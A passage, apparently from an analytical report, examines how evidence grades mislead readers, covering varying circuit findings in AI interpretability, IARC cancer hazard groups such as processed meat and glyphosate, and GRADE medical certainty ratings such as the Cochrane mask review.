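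### Different circuits, perhaps the same computation

These conflicts would matter less if the circuits were different descriptions of one mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that they can be, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They extracted 75 circuits from five models that had to copy a repeated sequence of tokens, and varied how common those tokens were in the training data. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different edges, but the edges found for one group also helped with the others. In the four larger models, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction software samples from a set of interchangeable circuits.

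They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that each rule relied on different components. Their method found circuits that differed in both structure and function.

*Explanation Multiplicity* applied the same measures of agreement to GPT-2 small and got a different result. A typical pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined edges. The two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples, which is also the rate expected if each were right on a random 72% of examples. After correcting for chance, their agreement was almost zero (kappa 0.015), so the circuits were not interchangeable.

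Both results can be right because they concern different tasks and sources of variation. Makou and colleagues changed the input tokens and repeated the extraction with one algorithm, while the other study also changed the algorithm's settings. Even if the circuits had been interchangeable, the filed statements would still have misled inspectors. An inspector who reads that a behaviour depends on early layers will look for it there, and may not learn that another valid circuit lies mostly in late ones.

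The 73% figure comes from one small model and one task. The researchers preregistered a smaller replication on another model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when they published. They say the effect could be stronger or weaker in larger models, which have more components and so more room for circuits to differ. The study doesn't cover probes or steering, and it cannot show which of the conflicting claims is true.

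### An overlap that depended on breaking ties

Researchers can reach different conclusions about the same circuits depending on how they compare them. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of simple proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. They compared an ordinary model with one whose training had forced 75% of its weights to zero. To see whether the two relied on the same attention heads, they took the ten highest-scoring heads from each.

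The overlap was 0.666, or about eight shared heads out of ten. But many heads had identical scores, and the program broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, which favours the same heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or roughly one shared head in every two comparisons. The original overlap came largely from the tie-breaking rule, but a reader could have concluded from it that the models share a mechanism.

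Other claims about the same family of models held up. The team ranked three ways of starting reinforcement learning by the size of the resulting circuits, and the rankings agreed when they repeated the extraction or represented attention differently. In one sparse model, they also removed the components that appeared in circuits for multi-rule proofs but not in circuits for the corresponding single-rule proofs. Accuracy on the multi-rule proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher. A single grade for Sheng and Fu's paper would therefore misrepresent some of its claims about circuits, because some are fragile and others are fairly solid.

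### Two published explanations of one kind of network

Analysts can also disagree about what the parts of a network compute. A well-documented case involves small networks trained to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. The network receives two permutations and must output the single permutation equivalent to applying one after the other. Five objects have 120 permutations, which gives 14,400 possible inputs, few enough to test them all.

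In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda concluded that the network represents permutations as matrices and multiplies them. For inputs a and b, it would choose the answer c that maximises

tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹))

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for permutation a, c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c, and tr adds up the entries on a matrix's diagonal. If c is correct, the three matrices multiply to give the identity matrix, whose diagonal has the largest possible sum.

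Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup but found that neurons sort permutations into sets called cosets, such as all the permutations that put a certain object in a certain place. Twenty-five yes-or-no facts of that kind are enough to identify the answer. The researchers argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted this account equally well, and they couldn't reproduce the rest.

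They supported their account with interventions on 128 networks. The account predicted that reversing the sign of the signals from both inputs would not reduce accuracy, while reversing only one would ruin it. Accuracy was 100% with both reversed and 0% with only one reversed.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then ran the same interventions on a network that they knew the coset account could not describe. The results went in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but results consistent with it were only weak evidence for it.

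Wu and colleagues found structure that both earlier papers had missed. The matrices move a small set of vectors much as the permutations move objects, which explains both earlier patterns. To test an explanation, they used it to compute a guaranteed minimum accuracy faster than by trying every input. Their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks but gave no guarantee for roughly half, and the coset explanation gave no guarantee for any. They claim to understand only about half of the networks, even in this toy setting.

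Lan and colleagues use this history to ask how decision-makers can know which claims to trust. Someone grading the coset paper before the third paper appeared would have seen peer review, a clear hypothesis and successful interventions on many networks. The coset paper would have deserved a good grade under most of the proposed schemes. The grader could not have learned from the paper's own experiments that a network working differently could pass the same tests.

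### Assumptions that papers leave out

Such problems are harder to spot when papers don't state the assumptions behind their causal conclusions. The audits by Lin and Liu suggest that this is common. They found no dedicated section on these assumptions in 10 papers or in the abstracts of 30. The 10 included the original paper on the GPT-2 sentence task, which partly discussed what its conclusions depended on but didn't state the assumption that the circuit contains every route to the answer.

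None of the ten papers had a full test that could have refuted such an assumption, though three had a partial one. Lin and Liu judged that eight papers at least partly substituted a good score on some measure for a statement of assumptions. They found a clear substitution in 19 of the 30 abstracts when they resolved coders' disagreements strictly, and in 26 when they resolved them permissively. They chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts don't show how common the practice is across the field.

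### What a grade for one analysis omits

Suppose two analysts study the GPT-2 sentence task with different settings. One concludes that the circuit is in early layers, the other that it is in late layers. Both disabled parts of the model and measured the effect, so both have evidence from an intervention under Joshi and colleagues' ladder. Both claims could receive the same tier without either grader making a mistake. An overseer who receives only one report would see a respectable tier and have no sign that the opposite claim could have earned it too.

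A single analysis, however careful, can't show how much results vary across reasonable analyses. Using more prompts would make the answer more precise for one set of choices, but it wouldn't show what other choices would have given. A single tier can't record that variation either, so "Tier 3" could describe a claim that nearly every analysis supports or one that 41% support.

An overseer would need at least one more figure, such as the share of analyses that produced the filed claim. *Explanation Multiplicity* proposes a protocol in which the company lists the reasonable options for the analysis, justifies each with a citation, publishes the program that turns circuits into claims, and reports how often the filed claim came out and how many analyses it discarded. The regulator doesn't have to decide which options are correct, but it still has to judge whether the list is complete, because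 a company could improve its figure by leaving out options that lead to other claims.

### Could graders demand robustness checks first?

A defender of tiers could reply that a claim should have to pass this kind of test before it gets a high grade. That rule would help, because it would have revealed the overlap in attention heads in the Lean experiment and kept both GPT-2 claims out of the high tiers. Makou and colleagues suggest an easy version of the test, in which the analyst repeats the extraction and keeps only the edges that appear in most runs.

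It is hard to decide what should count as a robustness check. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) tested safety circuits in six models by repeating the analysis five times, each time on a random 80% of its 51 pairs of prompts. The refusal directions hardly changed, with similarities between 0.927 and 0.996, where 1 means identical. The paper concludes that the circuit reflects the model's own mechanisms rather than artefacts of the data. But two such samples share about 80% of their prompts on average, and the test varied only the prompts. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) lists six other things that a discovered circuit depends on, including the metric, the threshold and the search procedure. An executive who saw a box marked "robustness checked" would not know which of these the analysts had varied, if any.

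A claim can also pass several sensible checks and still be wrong about what the components do. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' effects were roughly additive, and the result carried over to rephrased and new questions. A reader might conclude that these neurons hold the model's knowledge of capitals.

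Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, and almost nothing changed. The activations were nearly constant across questions, so they could hardly have carried the answer to any particular question. Setting them to zero did damage because the model needed that constant signal. The usual control, a comparison with random neurons, could not reveal this.

In another experiment, Yavuz tested every subset of 12 selected neurons on questions like "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Copying activations from a simpler question into these neurons could change the answer from Scar to Simba. Across three models, the full group changed the answer to 28 such questions. For 17 of them, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. These experiments are small, and the models have at most 1.7 billion parameters.

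Requiring agreement would also reward vague claims. In the GPT-2 study, the easiest way to get every analysis to agree was to report a circuit of 5,000 edges or more, but the null baseline also produced agreement at that size. Graders would therefore have to check both that a claim is stable and that its content distinguishes it from a null baseline result.

Researchers can run thousands of analyses on GPT-2 small, but Lan and colleagues acknowledge that exhaustive testing becomes prohibitively expensive for frontier models. Anyone grading findings about those models would have to rely on a few analyses, and the choice of analyses could affect the grade.

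## Cancer hazard groups: certainty read as danger

Better checks would make a grade more accurate, but readers could still mistake what it measures. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the specialised cancer body of the World Health Organization (WHO), has had this problem for years. IARC sorts chemicals, foods, occupations and other "agents" into groups according to how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer. Many people read the groups as a ranking of danger, much as an executive might take a high confidence tier for a finding about deception to mean that a model deceives often.

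### How IARC assigns a group

For each evaluation, IARC brings a working group of scientists to Lyon for about eight days to grade three streams of evidence under the rules in its Preamble (IARC, 2019). Evidence from people is "sufficient" if the scientists can rule out chance, bias and confounding (the influence of some other factor) with reasonable confidence. It is "limited" if a causal link is credible but one of those explanations remains possible. Animal evidence is usually sufficient if an agent causes malignant tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species. Mechanistic evidence is about how an agent might cause cancer, for example by damaging DNA or suppressing the immune system. It is "strong" when several experimental systems give consistent results.

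The working group then combines the three grades. The table shows the main combinations that place an agent in each group, with the number of agents in July 2026 from ChemRadar's *Update the IARC Carcinogen List to the July 2026 Latest Version* (2026).

| Group | Official wording | Main route into the group | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in people | 135 |
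| 2A | Probably carcinogenic to humans | Two of: limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence. At least one must involve people or human cells | 98 |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic to humans | Only one of those three | 329 |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Most other cases | 498 |

Mechanistic evidence can move an agent a long way. Take a chemical that clearly causes tumours in animals but has inadequate evidence in people. Depending on the mechanistic evidence alone, it could end up in any of the four groups:

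| Mechanistic evidence | Group |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence that the animal mechanism doesn't operate in humans | 3 |
| Weak evidence, or strong evidence only from experimental systems | 2B |
| Strong evidence from human cells or tissues that the chemical acts like a carcinogen | 2A |
| Strong evidence of this kind from people exposed to the chemical | 1 |

The earlier rules, reprinted in *IARC Monographs*, a 2015 defence of the programme, allowed an upgrade to Group 1 only "exceptionally". The current rules drop that word. Someone who sees only "Group 1" therefore can't tell whether studies in people established the cancer link or the working group inferred it from animal and mechanistic evidence.

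IARC used to have a Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic to humans", which contained one chemical, caprolactam. The 2019 Preamble has no such group. If the evidence suggests that an agent is harmless, the working group puts it in Group 3 and may add a sentence calling it well studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity. Most agents in Group 3 don't get that sentence, and IARC warns that the group is not a finding of safety. Even specialists can miss such changes. *Mind the uncertainties* (Brynskog, Hultstrand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of public beliefs about cancer, still lists five groups, including Group 4.

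IARC stresses that its groups grade the evidence that an agent is a cancer hazard and don't measure risk, which is how likely cancer is at a given exposure. "Probably" and "possibly" have "no quantitative significance" in its scheme, and "strong" mechanistic evidence doesn't mean that an agent is potent. An agent in Group 2B could therefore cause more cancer than one in Group 1.

### Processed meat in October 2015

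On 26 October 2015, IARC (2015) announced that a working group of 22 experts had placed processed meat, such as bacon, ham and sausages, in Group 1 because they had found sufficient evidence in people that it causes colorectal cancer. They placed red meat in Group 2A because of limited evidence in people and strong mechanistic evidence. Under the current rules, the limited evidence in people alone would have put red meat in Group 2B.

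The label "Group 1" doesn't show that the experts were split. Sandman (2016), in *Processed Meats, Cancer, and Risk Communication*, reports that 15 of the 22 voted for Group 1, while the others abstained or preferred another group. Sandman, a risk communication specialist, still thinks the classification is probably right.

Tobacco and asbestos are also in Group 1. A few days before the announcement, the *Telegraph* reported on an apparent leak under a headline calling processed meats "as big a cancer threat as smoking". The statistician Thomas Lumley corrected this in his blog post *Bacon vs cigarettes*, pointing out that Group 1 also contains plutonium, sunlight and Chinese-style salted fish, which aren't all equally dangerous. The newspaper probably hadn't seen IARC's press release, so poor wording there is unlikely to explain the headline. Knowing which group processed meat would join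 seems to have been enough to cause the mistake.

It's harder to say how common the mistake was. Lawrence, in *Risk Assessment and Processed Meats*, complained of headlines that presented bacon as the new smoking. But PBS quoted headlines from the *New York Times* and NPR that said only that meat was linked to cancer or caused it. Sandman looked for stories that flatly claimed IARC had found processed meat horribly dangerous, and found none. He found more reporters who thought the announcement misleading than reporters who seemed misled by it. None of these writers counted headlines systematically. Sandman still suspects that a story that opens by reporting that WHO says bacon causes cancer will leave readers with an exaggerated idea of the danger, whatever the later paragraphs explain.

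Three days after the announcement, WHO issued a clarification, which 3tres3's *WHO put into context the report on the relationship of the consumption* (2015) reprinted. WHO said that IARC's review didn't ask people to stop eating processed meat, but indicated that eating less could reduce the risk of colorectal cancer. The clarification corrected a misunderstanding about dietary advice but didn't explain the difference between hazard and risk. The Irish Farmers Journal reported the clarification in *WHO clarifies report on processed meat link to cancer* and wrote that processed meat was now in the same "category of cancer risk" as tobacco and asbestos.

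A separate question-and-answer page did address the comparison with smoking, saying that sharing a group with tobacco "does NOT mean that they are all equally dangerous". That didn't end the confusion either. Science Feedback's *Claim that the World Health Organization finds "bacon as harmful as cigarettes"* (2018) examined an article published almost three years later, in July 2018, which announced that WHO had officially declared bacon as harmful as cigarettes.

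### From 18% to an absolute risk

The press release gave one figure for the size of the effect: each 50 grams of processed meat eaten daily raises the risk of colorectal cancer by 18%. That is a relative increase, so its importance depends on the risk a person starts with. Sandman gives the lifetime risk of colorectal cancer in the United States as about 4.5%:

4.5% × 1.18 ≈ 5.3%

The difference is 0.8 percentage points, or about one extra case for every 120 people who eat that much every day. This is slightly rough because the 4.5% average already includes people who eat processed meat. The difference is smaller over a shorter period. Irish Farmers Journal gives a 50-year-old man's risk over the next ten years as 0.68%. An 18% increase would raise it to 0.80%, or one extra case for roughly every 800 such men.

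According to Sandman, smoking raises the lifetime risk of lung cancer by 1,500% to 3,000%, or 16 to 31 times the original risk. To compare absolute risks, the table uses an illustrative lifetime risk of 1% for non-smokers.

| Exposure | Cancer | Risk without it | Risk with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 g of processed meat a day | Colorectal | 4.5% | 5.3% | 0.8 points |
| Smoking | Lung | 1% (assumed) | 16% to 31% | 15 to 30 points |

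On these numbers, smoking adds about 19 to 37 times as much risk as the processed meat, not counting the other diseases smoking causes. Worldwide, according to Lawrence, processed meat causes 34 cancer deaths for every 1,000 caused by tobacco.

Kurt Straif, who then headed IARC's classification programme, said in the IARC release that an individual's risk from processed meat "remains small", but that the global effect matters for public health because so many people eat it. Someone deciding what to eat and a minister planning a health campaign could reasonably respond differently to the same risk figures, but the "Group 1" label does not include those figures.

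### What readers take the groups to mean

In 2011 IARC placed the radio-frequency fields from mobile phones in Group 2B, citing a study in which the heaviest users had a 40% higher risk of glioma, a type of brain cancer. *Do people understand IARC's 2B categorization of RF fields from cell phones?* (Wiedemann, Boerner and Repacholi, 2014) reports a test in which 2,013 students at the University of Innsbruck were shown part of IARC's press release. The researchers asked them what a 40% increase meant and offered five answers: 1 in 4, 4 in 10, 4 in 100, 1 in 40, or some number greater than zero.

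Most students chose 4 in 10. Only about 10% chose the last answer, which was correct because the text gave no starting risk. About 4.7 in 100,000 adults develop glioma each year, so a 40% increase would add 1.9 cases per 100,000. Even over 60 years of adult life, that would be roughly one extra case per 900 people.

The survey is limited because the students were volunteers from one university and "a number greater than zero" may have looked like a trick answer. The question also tested whether they understood relative risk, which is different from understanding the group. Wiedemann and colleagues report that most participants also misunderstood the phrase about the probability of carcinogenicity and greatly overestimated the possible risk. EMF Refugee's blog post *Comments on "Do people understand IARC's 2B categorization of RF fields"* (2014) dismisses the study as a polemic against IARC's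 experts but agrees that most laypeople don't understand "possibly carcinogenic".

People may also extend a classification to things it doesn't cover. *Generalisation increases risk perception for all sources of electromagnetic fields*, a commentary from Australia's radiation safety agency (ARPANSA), describes an experiment in which three groups read texts about electromagnetic fields. Perceived risk rose in all three. Readers who strongly believed that the cancer risk applied to such fields in general rated every source except mobile phones as riskier than other readers did. That belief may have come from earlier worries, so the experiment doesn't show that the IARC label caused it.

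Journalists can steer readers through their choice of examples. Understanding Uncertainty, a website on the public understanding of risk, noted that mobile phones seem dangerous when a newspaper lists them beside DDT and exhaust fumes, but fairly harmless beside coffee and talcum powder. Both comparisons used the same classification system and could be accurate.

None of these studies tested regulators or executives, who might read the labels more carefully than students do. They might also have staff who can explain them.

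### Aspartame, with an intake limit attached

One possible remedy is to publish the risk assessment together with the hazard group. WHO and IARC tried this in July 2023 with aspartame, an artificial sweetener. IARC placed it in Group 2B, while WHO kept its recommended maximum of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day and said that consuming up to that amount was safe, as Brynskog and colleagues recount.

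People can use the limit to work out how much they can consume. For a 70-kilogram adult, it is 2,800 milligrams a day, or 9 to 14 cans of diet drink if each contained 200 to 300 milligrams. Readers had no such limit for processed meat to consider alongside its Group 1 classification. WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (September 2026) explained that the data for the original assessment had not allowed a conclusion about whether a safe level exists. WHO was still preparing a guideline on how much to eat, eleven years after the Group 1 announcement.

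It is unknown whether the joint release prevented the misreading. No known study has compared people who saw both assessments with people who saw only the group. In April 2024, nine months after the release, Brynskog and colleagues asked 1,520 Swedes whether various things increase the risk of cancer. Artificial sweeteners weren't among the five things that a majority considered carcinogenic, although 63% said that food additives in general increase the risk. This might mean the reassurance worked, but the researchers had no survey from before the release and didn't ask whether people had heard of either assessment.

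A joint release can also confuse readers, because "possibly carcinogenic" and "safe" can sound like a contradiction. Both can be true, but readers who don't understand the difference between hazard and risk won't see why. They may decide that the experts disagree and follow whichever message they prefer.

WHO and IARC have kept the idea. The World Health Assembly asked them in 2017 to coordinate better, according to IARC's *Update on the Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026). Under the draft procedure in IARC's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026), they would communicate jointly when a hazard identification and a risk assessment are both available or imminent. That condition would exclude many agents, because risk assessments often come later or not at all.

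### Glyphosate and the duty to warn

A misread label can do more than frighten people if a law attaches consequences to it. In March 2015 IARC placed glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, in Group 2A. Kabat, a critic of the classification, writes in *Who's Afraid of Roundup* (2019) that the classification rested mainly on rodent studies and that regulators around the world had repeatedly found glyphosate safe. He also notes that IARC assesses hazard, while almost all other agencies assess risk.

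California's Proposition 65 requires companies to warn consumers about chemicals "known to the state" to cause cancer. The state bases its list partly on IARC's findings, and it added glyphosate in 2017 (Inside Class Actions, *Citing First Amendment Issues, Ninth Circuit Kills Prop 65 Glyphosate Warning Requirement*, 2023). IARC's working group had called glyphosate "probably" carcinogenic, but under California's law it became a chemical "known" to cause cancer, without any new evidence.

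Farming and business groups sued, arguing that the state violated their right to free speech by forcing them to make a statement. On 7 November 2023 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, agreed by two votes to one and upheld a permanent ban on enforcing the warning for glyphosate. ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Affirms that Businesses Have First Amendment Rights* quotes the majority's objection to compelled warnings about "a potential 'risk' never confirmed by any regulatory body". The majority also objected to warnings about a hazard that only a small part of the scientific community considered known. It thus treated hazard and risk as separate questions and found the warning unjustified on both.

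IARC's classification also helped start a wave of lawsuits in which people with cancer accused Monsanto, the maker of Roundup, of failing to warn them. One, *Monsanto v. Durnell*, reached the US Supreme Court after a verdict in Missouri. On 25 June 2026 the court ruled seven to two that federal pesticide law bars such claims (Axios, *Supreme Court blocks lawsuits over chemical risks*, 2026). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning, and Monsanto had to use that label. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that adding a warning would not conflict with federal law and that the majority had left the plaintiff without a remedy.

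The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning to extend to products under similar federal laws, including over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics. But the ruling concerned who decides what a label must say. RFD-TV's *Supreme Court Backs Federal Pesticide Label Authority Nationwide* stressed that the ruling doesn't declare glyphosate safe. Reading it as a scientific finding of safety would repeat the mistake in the opposite direction.

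The difference between hazard and risk doesn't explain the whole dispute. The EPA has resisted describing glyphosate as harmful at all, which suggests that it also disagrees with IARC about the evidence. Explaining the label better would help a legislator see that a Group 2A listing does not establish how much glyphosate people encounter or how much harm it does at that level, but it would not settle the disagreement about the evidence.

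### Do the groups mislead by design?

Sandman reduces the problem to two questions: "How bad is it?" and "How sure are you?" IARC's groups cover only how sure the agency is. He accuses the agency of writing the processed-meat release so that readers would confuse the two. The release gave the 18% increase in risk without the starting risk and didn't compare processed meat with smoking. It admitted that the individual risk was small, then gave reasons to worry anyway.

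These are fair criticisms of the release, but weak evidence of intent. Sandman infers the motive from the text and cites no internal documents. A writer trying to frighten people would have had good reason to leave out the sentence saying the risk was small. Lawrence, who also criticised the announcement, blamed poor communication.

The scheme is easy to misread, even when nobody is trying to mislead. The numbering looks like a ranking, and "probably carcinogenic" sounds like a statement about a person's chance of getting cancer. Until 2019, the title of IARC's series of evaluations referred to "carcinogenic risks", although the evaluations were about hazards. A WHO page still describes Group 2A as "the second highest hazard classification", which a reader could take to mean the second most dangerous group. The page also explains that the groups don't measure how likely cancer is, but someone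 who remembers only the phrase will miss that.

In its defence, IARC argues in the Preamble that identifying the causes of cancer is the first step in preventing it. Exposure may be widespread at low levels, and in many populations nobody has measured it. If IARC waited for a full risk assessment, it might say nothing about a real carcinogen for years. Exposure also varies between countries, so a single risk estimate would not apply to all of them. IARC therefore leaves decisions about regulation to governments, and its founding statute gives it no role in setting guidelines or policy.

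This is a good reason to assess hazards separately, but it doesn't justify every feature of the labels. IARC also writes that identifying a hazard "should trigger some action to protect public health", either directly or by prompting a risk assessment. A state that requires a warning as soon as IARC lists a chemical can cite this passage, and so can critics who want risk assessed first. A legislator can't tell from a chemical's group alone which response is appropriate.

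IARC could keep its separate step and still choose names that make it clearer what question the groups answer, such as "conclusive evidence that it can cause cancer" for Group 1. Wiedemann and colleagues recommend adding numbers to the verbal terms and comparing agents with familiar risks. Their survey showed that students misunderstood the existing wording, but it didn't test whether either change would help.

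## Medical certainty ratings: weak evidence read as no effect, and strong advice on weak evidence

Medicine's grading system, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), avoids one weakness of IARC's groups. Its users report the size of an effect alongside the certainty of the evidence and grade any resulting advice separately. Mercuri and Baigrie (2018) report that more than 100 organisations, including WHO, have adopted it, and Lan and colleagues cite it as a precedent for auditing interpretability. Readers still sometimes take weak evidence as proof that a treatment does nothing, and guideline panels often give strong advice on weak evidence.

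### How a body of evidence gets its level

In 2025 Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's developers, and his colleagues published a simplified version, Core GRADE, in seven articles. *Core GRADE 1* (2025) describes how reviewers start by specifying the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome. They then pool the relevant studies into one estimate with a 95% confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies. Reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence separately for each outcome, so the evidence for a drug can have high certainty for pain relief and low certainty for survival.

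Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 2*, pair the four levels with standard wording:

| Certainty | If the benefit looks important | If the effect looks too small to matter |
|---|---|---|
| High | The treatment has an important benefit | It has little to no benefit |
| Moderate | It likely has an important benefit | It likely has little to no benefit |
| Low | It may have an important benefit | It may have little to no benefit |
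| Very low | "We are very uncertain" | "We are very uncertain" |

Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, start at high certainty. Observational studies start at low, because people who received a treatment may differ from those who didn't in ways that nobody measured. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an exception. Bowel perforation within 30 days is very rare in people who haven't had a colonoscopy, so a study of 97,000 colonoscopy patients could show how often the procedure causes it (0.85 times per 1,000) without a comparison group.

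Reviewers can lower the level for five reasons. Risk of bias covers faults in how researchers ran the studies, such as letting patients know which treatment they were getting. Inconsistency means the studies disagree. Indirectness means they covered different patients, treatments or outcomes from those in the question. Imprecision means the interval is too wide to settle the question. Publication bias means unfavourable results probably exist but were never published. For example, the US drug regulator (FDA) judged 38 of 74 antidepressant trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published as though they had been positive.

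Removing weaker evidence can shrink the estimated effect without lowering the certainty rating. In hospital patients with pneumonia, six weaker trials suggested that corticosteroids shortened the stay by 4.4 days, while three better trials suggested 1.0 day. The reviewers used only the better trials and did not lower the certainty rating for bias.

Reviewers can also raise the certainty rating of observational evidence. If well-run studies find that a treatment or exposure more than doubles a risk, or more than halves it, reviewers consider raising the rating by one level. If the risk rises more than fivefold, or falls to less than a fifth, they consider raising the rating by two. Babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which justifies raising the rating by one level.

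Reviewers may also raise the level if larger doses have larger effects, but this can mislead them. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee. Heavier coffee drinkers also smoked more, and smoking was the cause.

### One interval, three levels

A GRADE certainty level applies to a particular claim, which GRADE's developers call the target of the rating. Reviewers choose a threshold, either zero effect or the smallest difference that patients would consider important, and rate how sure they are that the true effect lies on one side of it. If the confidence interval crosses the threshold, they usually lower the certainty by one level. They consider lowering it by two if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, or if "may" describes the result better than "likely".

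Suppose, with invented numbers, that faultless trials find that a drug leads to 12 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 30 fewer to 6 more. Patients consider a difference of 10 deaths per 1,000 important. The width of the interval gives the standard error, which measures how much the estimate could vary by chance:

(30 + 6) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 9.2

If nobody knew anything else about the drug, the probability that the true change in deaths is below some threshold t would be roughly

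Φ((t + 12) / 9.2)

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of a point. GRADE doesn't require this calculation, but it helps to show why the same interval can justify three levels:

| Question | Threshold t | Does the interval cross it? | Rough probability | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the drug cause fewer than 10 extra deaths per 1,000? | +10 | No | 99% | High |
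| Does it prevent any deaths? | 0 | Yes | 90% | Moderate |
| Does it prevent at least 10 deaths per 1,000? | −10 | Yes | 59% | Low |

Under Core GRADE, the estimate determines which of these answers the summary reports. Because the estimate of 12 is above the importance threshold of 10, reviewers who use that threshold would rate their certainty that the benefit is important, and the summary would read "low certainty". A hospital manager who saw only that label might think nobody knows whether the drug is dangerous, although the trials almost rule out a serious increase in deaths.

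A small change in the estimate can also reverse the wording. If the trials had found 9 fewer deaths, with an interval of the same width, the reviewers would instead rate their certainty that the drug makes little or no difference. The summary would change from "may have an important benefit" to "may have little to no benefit", even though the probability of an important benefit would fall only from 59% to 46%.

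The choice of threshold matters in real reviews too. Guyatt and colleagues discuss trials in which corticosteroids led to 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 pneumonia patients, with an interval from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. Reviewers lower the level of certainty if the smallest important difference is 10 deaths, because the interval crosses it, but not if it is 5. The level given to the same trials therefore depends on a judgement about what patients value.

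### Masks and "no difference"

"May have little to no benefit" is easily misread as "doesn't work", because a reader only has to overlook the word "may". Cochrane, an international network that produces systematic reviews of health evidence, published a review of masks in January 2023 that became a well-known example. Its reviewers, led by Tom Jefferson, pooled trials that compared people who were asked to wear masks with people who weren't.

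For illness resembling flu or Covid-19, the relative risk was 0.95, with an interval from 0.84 to 1.09, which is compatible with anything from 16% fewer illnesses to 9% more. For laboratory-confirmed infections, it was 1.01, with a much wider interval from 0.72 to 1.42. The reviewers gave both results moderate certainty and wrote that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference".

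In February the *New York Times* ran a column headlined "The Mask Mandates Did Nothing". On 10 March, Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, published a statement calling the claim that the review showed "masks don't work" an "inaccurate and misleading interpretation". She wrote that the review had examined whether promoting mask wearing slows the spread of respiratory viruses, and that the results were inconclusive. The review could not establish whether wearing a mask reduces a person's own risk, partly because many people in the trials didn't wear their masks consistently. Cochrane accepted responsibility for not making the wording clearer from the start.

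Some commentators dropped the "probably" from "probably makes little or no difference", but even the original wording was generous about the certainty of the laboratory results. Suppose that 10% of people would catch a confirmed infection without masks. The wider interval would then run from 28 fewer infections per 1,000 people to 42 more. If a difference of 10 per 1,000 matters, that range includes both an important benefit and an important harm. Core GRADE, which came out two years later, would usually lower such a result by two levels, to low certainty.

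Eftekharizadeh's verdict of "not established" about an AI model is open to the same misreading.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

Guideline panels give each recommendation its own grade, strong or conditional (also called weak). WHO's *Introduction to guidelines* explains that most people in the situation would want to follow a strong recommendation. A majority would also want to follow a conditional one, but many would not.

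High certainty doesn't always lead to strong advice. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy for a type of advanced lung cancer. Good trials show that it extends life by a few months on average, but it also has unpleasant and harmful effects. Patients could reasonably disagree about whether the extra months are worth those effects, so a panel may make only a weak recommendation.

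Guyatt (2025) writes in *Core GRADE 7* that panels should generally make strong recommendations only when the certainty of the evidence is high or moderate. WHO's panels often did otherwise. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence* (2014) examined 43 WHO guidelines, approved between 2007 and 2012, that graded both evidence and advice. Of their 289 strong recommendations, about 55% rested on weak evidence, with 95 based on low-certainty evidence and 65 on very low.

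That figure alone doesn't show that the panels were wrong, because GRADE's developers accept strong advice on weak evidence in five situations. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* lists them in a table that Guyatt supplied:

| Situation | Strong recommendation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A treatment might save lives in a life-threatening illness | For the treatment | Oseltamivir for avian flu, judging by its effects on seasonal flu |
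| The benefit is uncertain but the harm is well established | Against the treatment | Azathioprine with prednisone for a lung-scarring disease |
| Two options seem equally good, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | For the safer or cheaper one | Antibiotics instead of radiotherapy for an early lymphoma linked to a stomach bacterium |
| Two options are known to be equally good, and one may be more harmful | Against the possibly more harmful one | Avoiding some newer blood thinners in pregnancy |
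| A treatment might cause catastrophic harm | Against the treatment | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

In each situation, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. Because the reasoning depends on what is at stake, weak evidence that a treatment might be catastrophic can be enough to refuse it, while equally weak evidence that a treatment might be safe may not be enough to use it. The certainty grade alone doesn't show which situation applies.

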